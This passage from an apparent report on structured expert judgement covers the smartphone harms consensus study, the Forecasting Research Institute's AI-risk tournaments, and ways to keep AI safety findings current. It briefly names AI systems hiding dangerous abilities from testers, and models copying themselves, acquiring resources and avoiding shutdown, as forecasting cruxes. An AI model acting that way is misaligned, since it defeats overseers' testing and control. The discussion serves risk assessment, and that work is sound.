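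Haidt and Rausch accept the cautious summaries but argue that most decisions don't require near-certainty. They think legislators should use the standard of civil courts, which decide for whichever side is probably right, rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. They think parents should use an even lower standard, since parents take precautions whenever a product might be dangerous. By the civil standard, they say, the first survey supports all 26 claims. For 21 of them, at least five experts chose "probably true" for every one who chose "probably false".

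They are right that people often have to act before scientists agree. The survey also supports their narrower point against a 2024 claim by Przybylski and three colleagues, who wrote that most scholars had reached a consensus that concerns about general social media use were unwarranted. Even an unbalanced panel is good evidence against such a consensus, because it contains dozens of researchers who disagree.

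The ratios are much weaker support for legislation. A reader of After Babel noticed that many of the claims are only that phones "can cause" a harm. Chocolate can cause allergic reactions, the reader pointed out, but it rarely does. An expert who thinks one teenager in a thousand loses sleep over a phone could still call the sleep claim probably true. A legislator needs to know how common and how serious the harm is, and what downsides a restriction would have. Haidt and Rausch call the downsides of their proposals minimal, but some panel members warned that blanket restrictions could hurt gay, transgender and disabled teenagers who rely on social media for support.

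### Studies that nobody could find

The psychologist Ruben Arslan (2025), in *Consensus*, examined the kinds of evidence the experts had reported for each claim. For causal claims, the options ranged from "no evidence, only opinions, perspectives, general theory or anecdotes" to large-scale causal evidence from several field studies, meaning studies in real-world settings with objective measures. Experts could choose more than one option.

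Arslan found 76 answers in which experts ticked both the "no evidence" box and at least one box reporting evidence. In 59 of them, the only other box ticked was for correlational evidence, so the expert might have meant that the claim rested on theory plus some correlations. But if experts read the options differently from one another, the counts are hard to interpret. The published chart adds to the difficulty because its percentages are shares of all the boxes ticked, not of experts.

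More seriously, several experts reported that causal field studies show social media makes girls compare their looks with other people's, but Arslan found no field studies in the final summary of the evidence on that claim. He then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the experts' answers with the evidence cited for the other causal claims. In total, it listed seven claims for which a substantial share of answers reported causal field evidence but the summary cited none.

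Arslan checked only the first of the seven by hand. The model estimated the percentages from the chart and wrongly treated them as shares of experts. A study can also exist without appearing in a summary, as the dispute over the addiction experiment shows. Still, Capraro himself considers the evidence for most of the claims weak and correlational, so some experts probably did overstate it. Nobody can ask them which studies they had in mind, because the organisers kept individual answers anonymous.

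Capraro commented on a draft of Arslan's post, and Arslan acknowledges that the three later surveys may have corrected such errors. Such corrections would improve the final summaries but would not help Haidt and Rausch's argument, which relies on beliefs the experts reported before the review. Capraro and colleagues similarly warn in their paper that readers should treat the first-survey beliefs as opinion where the evidence is preliminary.

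Organisers can prevent most of this by requiring anyone who reports strong evidence to cite it. An anonymous expert can still name a study, and the rest of the panel can then look it up.

### The researchers who stayed out

Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, all prominent sceptics, are missing from the author list. The organisers invited each of them personally and say that some may have answered anonymously. According to After Babel, Ferguson said he answered the first survey and then left. Arslan names Orben, Przybylski and the psychologist Lucy Foulkes among scholars who seem to have stayed out or dropped out, and says he knows of at least two cases in which they did so because they distrusted the process. Haidt and Rausch know of several well-known experts on the other side who also quit, because they found the summaries too weak.

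The organisers reply that the panel was still diverse. For 25 of the 26 claims, at least one expert chose "probably true" and at least one chose "probably false". Sixty-five experts made 250 critical comments, and one cited sceptic, Douglas Parry, became an author. The organisers found some evidence that critical experts were more likely to drop out, but they argue that they addressed these experts' comments, so the final text still reflects their views. That may be true of the text, but the percentages exclude everyone who left.

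Most of the missing sceptics would presumably have accepted a summary saying that the evidence was insufficient, so their absence hardly affects those percentages. It could have affected the ratios in the first survey more. Suppose 110 people rated the claim about social deprivation, with 73 choosing "probably true" and 19 "probably false", which roughly matches the published shares. That ratio is nearly 4 to 1, but it would have fallen below 2 to 1 if 20 more sceptics had joined and all chosen "probably false".

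### A new title

*A Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Impacts of Smartphone and Social Media* first appeared on 17 May 2025. A later version is titled *A collective review on some potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*. Its abstract replaces the percentages with "a large majority" and adds that the panel found insufficient evidence for most of the other claims.

There is no known public explanation for the change. Peer reviewers may have asked for it, or the team may have been responding to critics such as Arslan, but both are guesses. The new title suits the study better, because the statements the panel agreed on mostly describe the research literature. It came after the interviews and newsletter posts, and Haidt's online list of publications, *Academic Articles*, still used the old title in June 2026.

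### Three expert reports with different sources

Before the Delphi study, three American institutions had reviewed the subject in more traditional ways and reached different conclusions. In 2023 the US Surgeon General's Office called for policies that further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies found that the research didn't show that social media changes teenagers' health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that social media is not inherently beneficial or harmful.

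*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026), written for the 2026 World Happiness Report, compared the sources of these reports. Together the institutions cited 617 different journal articles. Only four (0.6%) appeared in all three reports, and another 20 appeared in two.

The low overlap is partly due to the different lengths of the lists. The National Academies cited 527 articles, the APA 77 and the Surgeon General's Office 64. Even if the longest list had included everything on the other two, at most about 12% of the articles could have appeared in all three. Still, only four articles did, out of a possible 64.

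The institutions cited different sets of studies but relied on similar kinds of research, so the choice of studies doesn't fully explain their different conclusions. Of the 355 articles that were mainly about social media, only 17% used methods that could plausibly support a causal conclusion, and this share did not differ significantly among the three reports. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski attribute much of the disagreement to how the institutions interpreted and presented their sources. For example, the APA supported its claim that infinite scrolling is particularly risky for young people by citing a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media. About a fifth of the APA's citations were to work by members of its advisory panel.

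Przybylski is a party to the wider dispute, and the judgements about misleading citations involve more discretion than the counts. The counts are easy to check, though the researchers used an AI system to classify the articles from their abstracts.

The Delphi study partly addressed this problem by pooling references. Its experts suggested 1,400, and everyone on the panel could read and criticise the same summaries. But the organisers describe their literature reviews as guidance, not systematic reviews. If most of a panel comes from one camp, most of its references will too. If a librarian ran a systematic search before the first round, both camps would start from a common list.

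### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could easily repeat the confusion about what the experts had agreed on. Suppose 95% of its members accept the statement "The evidence that AI systems can hide dangerous abilities from testers is preliminary." People who expect a disaster and people who don't could both accept this, and a newspaper might report that 95% of experts agree about AI deception. Organisers can make this less likely by always reporting members' views on the claim and on the evidence in one sentence, such as "40% think the claim is true, and 95% think the evidence is preliminary." They could also write the press release's opening sentence in advance, with blanks for the numbers, and have members of both camps approve it.

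The choice of claims would also matter in an AI safety exercise. If every claim came from a book by one well-known pessimist about AI, optimists would have good reason not to take part, however fairly the organisers treated the answers. Each camp could instead write half the claims, and sceptics could join the core group before drafting begins. The smartphone organisers invited critics to help revise the summaries, but only after the list of claims was fixed.

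The two main international AI reports share some of their experts. Counting shared citations takes little work and would help readers judge how much each report adds to the other.

Questions about rare disasters need numerical probabilities, so the answer format should not carry over to AI safety. "Probably true" and "probably false" are tolerable options for a claim about school phone bans, but someone who sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe would have to answer "probably false", just like someone who sees no chance at all. The first person may support expensive precautions, while the second may support none.

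Summaries of existing evidence are also less useful for AI. Teenagers have used smartphones for well over a decade, so a reader can learn much of what there is to know from a good summary. If a claim is about systems that nobody has built, nearly everyone on a panel could agree to a summary saying that there is no direct evidence yet, but this consensus wouldn't address the dispute.

Finally, researchers could settle more of the smartphone dispute by experiment. Haidt and Rausch propose randomly assigning whole schools or towns to go phone-free or delay social media. AI researchers can run trials of single steps towards a disaster, as they did with novices in a laboratory, but they can't run a trial of the disaster itself. A panel may therefore have to rely on judgement for much longer when it assesses the claims that divide AI experts most.

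## Whether structured procedures narrow disagreement about AI risk

Experts who can't settle a dispute by experiment may still be able to narrow it by exchanging reasons under good rules. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice on the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, and wide disagreement remained both times.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and reach estimates both groups could accept.

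Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on who had made the most useful comments, and the winners received cash prizes.

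The organisers could not pay forecasters this decade for being right about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer and score higher the closer they get. People who are good at predicting their colleagues' opinions may not be more accurate about the risks themselves. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that people who scored well also gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

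The table gives the final medians. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
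| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the private first stage, the AI experts had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this convergence. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which could have reassured the experts without anyone persuading them, and the statistical test treated forecasts as independent although participants had been reading one another's for months. The experts were also far more likely to drop out (51%, against 19% of the superforecasters), so some of the change could reflect who stayed. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither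 side materially moved the other.

Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts seems to have been about what happens after very capable AI arrives, not whether it will arrive this century. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from nine times, though the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

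The groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Karger suggests that future projects might make more progress by asking people who disagree about the size of a risk which policies they would support.

The estimates may depend on how the organisers asked for them. When the institute surveyed members of the public, they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. When a later survey asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. The effect on superforecasters and AI experts would probably be smaller, because they are more used to thinking about small probabilities, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.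 Some of the gap between the two groups could come from how each handles small numbers.

### The adversarial collaboration

Some of the tournament's participants explained the lack of movement by saying that they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to work through complicated assumptions. A smaller project with more direct conversation might have done better, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried one in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the institute's 2024 report on the project.

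The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group had 11 domain experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants were forecasting existential catastrophe, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their revisions to the arguments they had heard. The extreme panel used earlier to compare pooling formulas, with half its members at 0.1% and half at 25%, is therefore close to a real one.

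Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. That is a fair reading, though the groups did not put in equal time, and the institute itself wonders whether in-person meetings or a longer commitment would help. The choice of participants also limits the result. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, helped find the concerned experts. The two groups were chosen because their views were far apart, which made persuasion difficult, and experts with less settled views might move more.

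#### How much the cruxes explained

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

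Karger's approximate figures for the sceptics show how a question can matter a great deal and still be expected to change little. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance by 2030 and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, a forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

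where *x* is the estimate if no such finding appears. This gives *x* = 0.09%. The sceptics were therefore 99% sure that they would end up almost exactly where they had begun.

Suppose the concerned group gives the finding a 25% chance, and would raise its estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 40% if the finding came and lower it to 20% if it didn't. A sceptic who is sure the finding won't come expects the concerned group's estimate to drop by five points. A concerned expert expects the sceptics' estimate to rise, on average, to about 0.3%. Each side expects the evidence to move the other towards its own view, so an organiser estimating how far a question will close the gap has to say whose forecast of the answer they are using. The institute was working on a measure of this kind, which it calls counterpart credences.

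By the institute's measure, one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap between the median members of the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute had hoped for more, but it points out that a single question that could remove most of a disagreement is unlikely to exist, because if one did, the people involved would already disagree less. Several questions together could do more than one, but the organisers had not asked how the answers were related, so they could not work out how much a combination would shift anyone's view.

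The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Research that answered one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views. Neither group treated AI's near-term economic effects, or progress on many ordinary capabilities, as strong cruxes, although people often bring these up in public arguments about AI risk.

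One very informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers may be sensible, because a respected colleague who changes position has probably seen a good reason to. But it means members of each group did not judge independently, so organisers who want to know what convinced them would have to find out who changed position first.

#### Agreement over a longer period

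The two groups gave much closer forecasts when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

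The concerned participants and the sceptics differed on what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or expected that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

The organisers changed both the period and the definition of harm, and the sceptics' 30% doesn't show which change brought the groups together. It therefore doesn't establish that the sceptics agree about the danger and only expect it later. If their 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, it would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100, more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must think that the danger will be greater in later centuries, that most of the bad outcomes would fall short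 of existential catastrophe, or both. The distinction matters because a government might prepare differently for a slow decline in human well-being than for extinction within decades.

### Explaining the lack of convergence

The institute thinks the groups had different views of how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

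People who start this far apart can agree about new evidence and still end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% see the same test result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The sceptic's odds triple from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. The expert's triple from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. The gap between them doubles from about 25 percentage points to about 50. To bring the sceptic to 50%, the result would have to be 999 times as likely in the catastrophic world, and it would then take the expert to 99.7%.

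The lack of convergence therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Karger and colleagues write that it would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, meaning people who revise their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. That is true if such people began with the same assumptions and treated each other's opinions as evidence, but people who began with different assumptions needn't end up agreeing.

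Another explanation is that neither side accepted what the other offered as evidence. Karger recalled an expert in the tournament who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Exchanges like that one made no progress, but people did revise their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had missed. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for predicting the future and wanted demonstrations.

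Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about who was to blame for the concerned group's failure to persuade the superforecasters. One suggested that the group had to argue at length, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader considered the failure to persuade people chosen for their predictive record strong evidence that the argument wasn't good enough. That depends on how well the superforecasters' record carries over to AI, and their short-range forecasts give some idea of this.

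Karger and colleagues favor an explanation based on incentives. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so as the risk of being proved wrong fell. As support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

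The pattern in the forecasts fits another explanation equally well, because someone who expects AI progress to start slowly and then accelerate would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Karger made much the same point to Rodriguez and Harris when he noted that an exponential curve looks flat near its start. The overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence of a bias, since they suggest that people mistook the views common in their own circle for those of the whole group. But people who misjudged their colleagues could still be right about AI.

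Researchers could test the incentive explanation by adding prizes that pay out soon. That would work for short-range questions, but the collaboration's weak cruxes suggest that answering them correctly would leave most of the long-range dispute unresolved. Organisers can instead try to identify more exactly what the groups disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Under that scheme, the institute's two groups differed mainly on causal premises, such as how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. They may also have differed on a definition. Karger suspects that the sceptics and the concerned group imagined different things when they agreed that AI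 would surpass people at 95% of cognitive work.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about events in the following few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

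| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four events are far from independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. If they amount to one surprise, they favor the experts' view of AI by only two or three to one. If they were independent, they would favor it by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns.

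The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists seem to have expected a lot from their own technologies, and AI happened to be the one that exceeded expectations.

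Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

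The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range judgement to trust, but it found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-run risks. The superforecasters' record therefore gives little support to their low estimate of extinction risk, particularly as that record comes mostly from geopolitical questions over a year or two. The experts' forecasts on the AI benchmarks give little support to their risk estimates either, because a person may be right that models will soon do difficult mathematics and wrong about whether those models will kill people.

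Recruitment could also have biased either group in either direction. Karger said three superforecasters declined to participate because they thought the risks were negligible, and suggested that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to participate.

He advises decision-makers to try both groups' figures and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It is worth paying up to 0.19% of the value at stake on the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, and up to 1.5% on the AI experts' figure of 3%. If the precaution costs less than the lower amount, a government needn't decide whom to believe. If the cost falls between the two amounts, the decision depends on which group the government believes, and the tournament's results so far don't justify choosing either with confidence.

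### The expert panel and the forecasts of 2026

The tournament measured opinion only once, and its last forecasts were made in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Repeated surveys can show whether opinions converge as evidence accumulates, without any organised debate.

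The experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the adversarial collaboration had shown that people can expect powerful AI in the same century and still disagree about the danger.

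In 2022, superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about rapid AI progress. By this measure they no longer are, and they are also more optimistic about AI's ability to forecast. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the 2024 superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

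Those dates may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now appear to be about as accurate as the 2024 superforecasters. It does not claim that the systems have surpassed the superforecasters, which is what the panel was forecasting. A test of whether one leading system, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give no reason to reject equal accuracy, though they don't prove it.

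*Not So Fast* disputes the comparison, but its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer. Its main objection seems to be that the human baseline becomes outdated as AI systems improve, a flaw that the new round of human forecasts planned for autumn 2026 would fix only temporarily. Good Judgment also reports that AI has not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It adds that professional forecasters on Metaculus have beaten AI systems in every quarterly contest there. Contests with current human forecasts are a fairer test of who is better today, but they cover only short-term questions.

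The institute also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts in the tournament made the same error, although forecasters don't always make it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, in which the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

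Before a panel rates a claim about future abilities, an organiser could use these records to show its members the current trend, where it would lead if it continued, and how far past panels' forecasts fell short. Members could still predict a departure from the trend, but they would have to explain why.

### Rival theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have tried a stricter form of adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on the tests before anyone collects data. In the best-known case, the COGITATE consortium tested two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important part. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with the way a system integrates information,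 and expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

Leading supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and committed to predictions, which the consortium preregistered along with the analysis. Researchers committed to neither theory carried out the work. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images such as faces, objects and letters.

The consortium announced its first results in 2023 and published the full study in *Nature* in 2025. Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but it was mostly absent.

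Neither theory was abandoned after the failures, and the announcement led to a dispute. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to media coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had passed a test, and argued that the experiments had examined predictions with little connection to its central ideas. Other researchers, including some who reject the theory, thought the label was unjustified and damaging to the field.

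The objection about central ideas points to a general weakness of the method. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from another adversarial collaboration, INTREPID, explains how this weakness arises. An experiment meant to distinguish several theories needs a prediction from each. Some theories yield one only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it, and the search for a test that suits everyone may settle on a point peripheral to all the theories. If the prediction fails, supporters can reasonably drop the extra assumption and keep the theory.

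Changes of mind are uncommon in adversarial collaborations generally. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of participants in which about 34% of answers described someone revising their beliefs, 24% described no revision, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they now knew when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. One thought that only theories and evidence mattered, not scientists' beliefs. By that standard, COGITATE succeeded because it produced data that both theories have to explain, even if their supporters disagree as much as before.

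The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI produced no comparable data, since its participants only exchanged arguments and forecasts. But they did commit to how far each possible result should change their minds, which the consciousness theorists usually leave open. The institute's *adversarial-collab* files include each person's conditional forecasts under an alias. When the questions resolve in 2030, the institute can ask the same people again and see whether the sceptics who said they would move from 0.1% to 1% do so, or decide that the test was irrelevant.

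## Keeping findings current as AI changes

A finding starts to age when the panel rates it, which can be long before anyone reads it. Saeri and colleagues' study of AI risks appeared in June 2026, but its ratings date from autumn 2025. OpenAI's main model was GPT-5 when the survey began. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, weeks after the results came out (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). At the US government's request, it had first limited access to trusted partners to allow time for capability tests. The government had also asked Anthropic to restrict two earlier models because of concerns about cyberattacks. The experts knew none of this when they rated the risk from weapons and cyberattacks.

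*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study of the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the best AI systems can complete at least half the time. That length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. At that pace, it doubles roughly every four and a half months, so it would have grown three- or fourfold between the middle of the survey and its publication.

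A rating can still hold after AI improves, because the expert may have already allowed for the improvement. Claims go out of date at different speeds. What happened in the 2025 laboratory trial will not change. A claim about how much mid-2025 models help novices would need revising only if someone found new evidence about those models, but it becomes less useful as people stop using them. A claim about "current models" goes out of date fastest, because its subject changes with every release. Organisers should therefore decide how long readers can rely on each claim.

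### Expiry dates and triggers

The simplest remedy is to print an expiry date on each finding. After that date, the organisers mark the finding as expired until the panel rates it again, though it may still be correct.

Panel members can help choose the verdict's expiry date. Suppose they think each new generation of models has a 20% chance of changing the verdict, and a generation arrives every four months. The verdict then has a 64% (0.8²) chance of still holding after two generations, or eight months, and a 51% (0.8³) chance after a year. Organisers who want at least a 60% chance that the verdict still holds would set the expiry at eight months.

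Expiry dates take up experts' time. If 30 of a report's 100 findings expire every six months and the other 70 every two years, the panel has to do an average of 95 re-ratings a year. Tired members may confirm their old ratings without reading the new evidence.

Organisers can also name events in advance that would reopen a finding before its scheduled date, such as a new trial of a certain size. Someone has to watch for them and decide whether one has happened, and a company may withhold the relevant result. The choice of events can also bias the findings. If only alarming results reopen a claim, early re-ratings will tend to push its rating up. Defining the events by the kind of study is safer, because a result in either direction then counts.

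No list of triggers covers every surprise. As a partial remedy, organisers could ask each member for a range that they are 80% sure will contain the best score on a relevant test at the expiry date. If the score moves outside most members' ranges before then, they misjudged the pace of progress and should rate the claim again. If it stays inside, a new model is not in itself a reason to do so. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, so this rule would cause some false alarms.

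### Short updates and standing panels

The International AI Safety Report supplements its full editions with short updates, each on one subject. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Two Key Updates came out between them, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (Australian Government, *First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025). The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

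The two updates had fewer writers than the full report and, it seems, a narrower review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 33 writers besides the chair, compared with 18 for the first update and 13 for the second. It also lists about 30 civil society organisations, 18 industry reviewers and about 70 informal reviewers, while the first update lists five people who commented and the second lists three. Both updates kept the government-nominated advisory panel and the senior advisers.

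These lists may understate how much review the updates received. The Australian Government names four Australian organisations as contributors, but the updates' acknowledgements don't mention them. The University of Maryland says that contributors to the main report wrote, advised on and reviewed the first update, which suggests that the organisers relied mostly on people already involved.

The smaller teams were also less varied. Sayash Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who disagree about how fast AI will change the world, helped write the full report but neither update. Arvind Narayanan, who developed the normal-technology argument with Kapoor, was a senior adviser on both updates. The project's principles allow a report to record dissenting views when differences persist, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). However, a short update leaves less room for them.

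A narrower review is reasonable for the sake of speed when an update mostly reports measurements, because readers can check them. For example, the first update reported that the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. A narrower review is harder to justify for judgements about how dangerous a capability is, because the missing reviewers might have disagreed.

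The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans something similar. The UN General Assembly (2025) asked it for one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". On its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel promises briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues" before the next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027. It is unclear how much review a brief will get. If six specialists write one and the other 34 members have a week to object, their silence would be weak evidence of agreement. Each brief should therefore list who reviewed it and who rated each finding.

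The panel's main advantage is that nobody has to recruit a new group for each question. According to Minkara, its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029. When the same people rate a claim twice, a change in the result reflects a change of mind. But members may defend positions they have already taken, and if all 40 leave at once, readers won't be able to tell whether a change in the results comes from changed opinions or changed membership. Organisers of a standing panel can stagger the terms, or have outgoing and incoming members rate the same claims once.

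A standing set of questions also helps readers compare results over time. An expert panel for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence answers the same 12 questions every five years (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). That is far too slow for claims about current models. The 2026 panel observed that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be today.

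### Replacing the panel with language models

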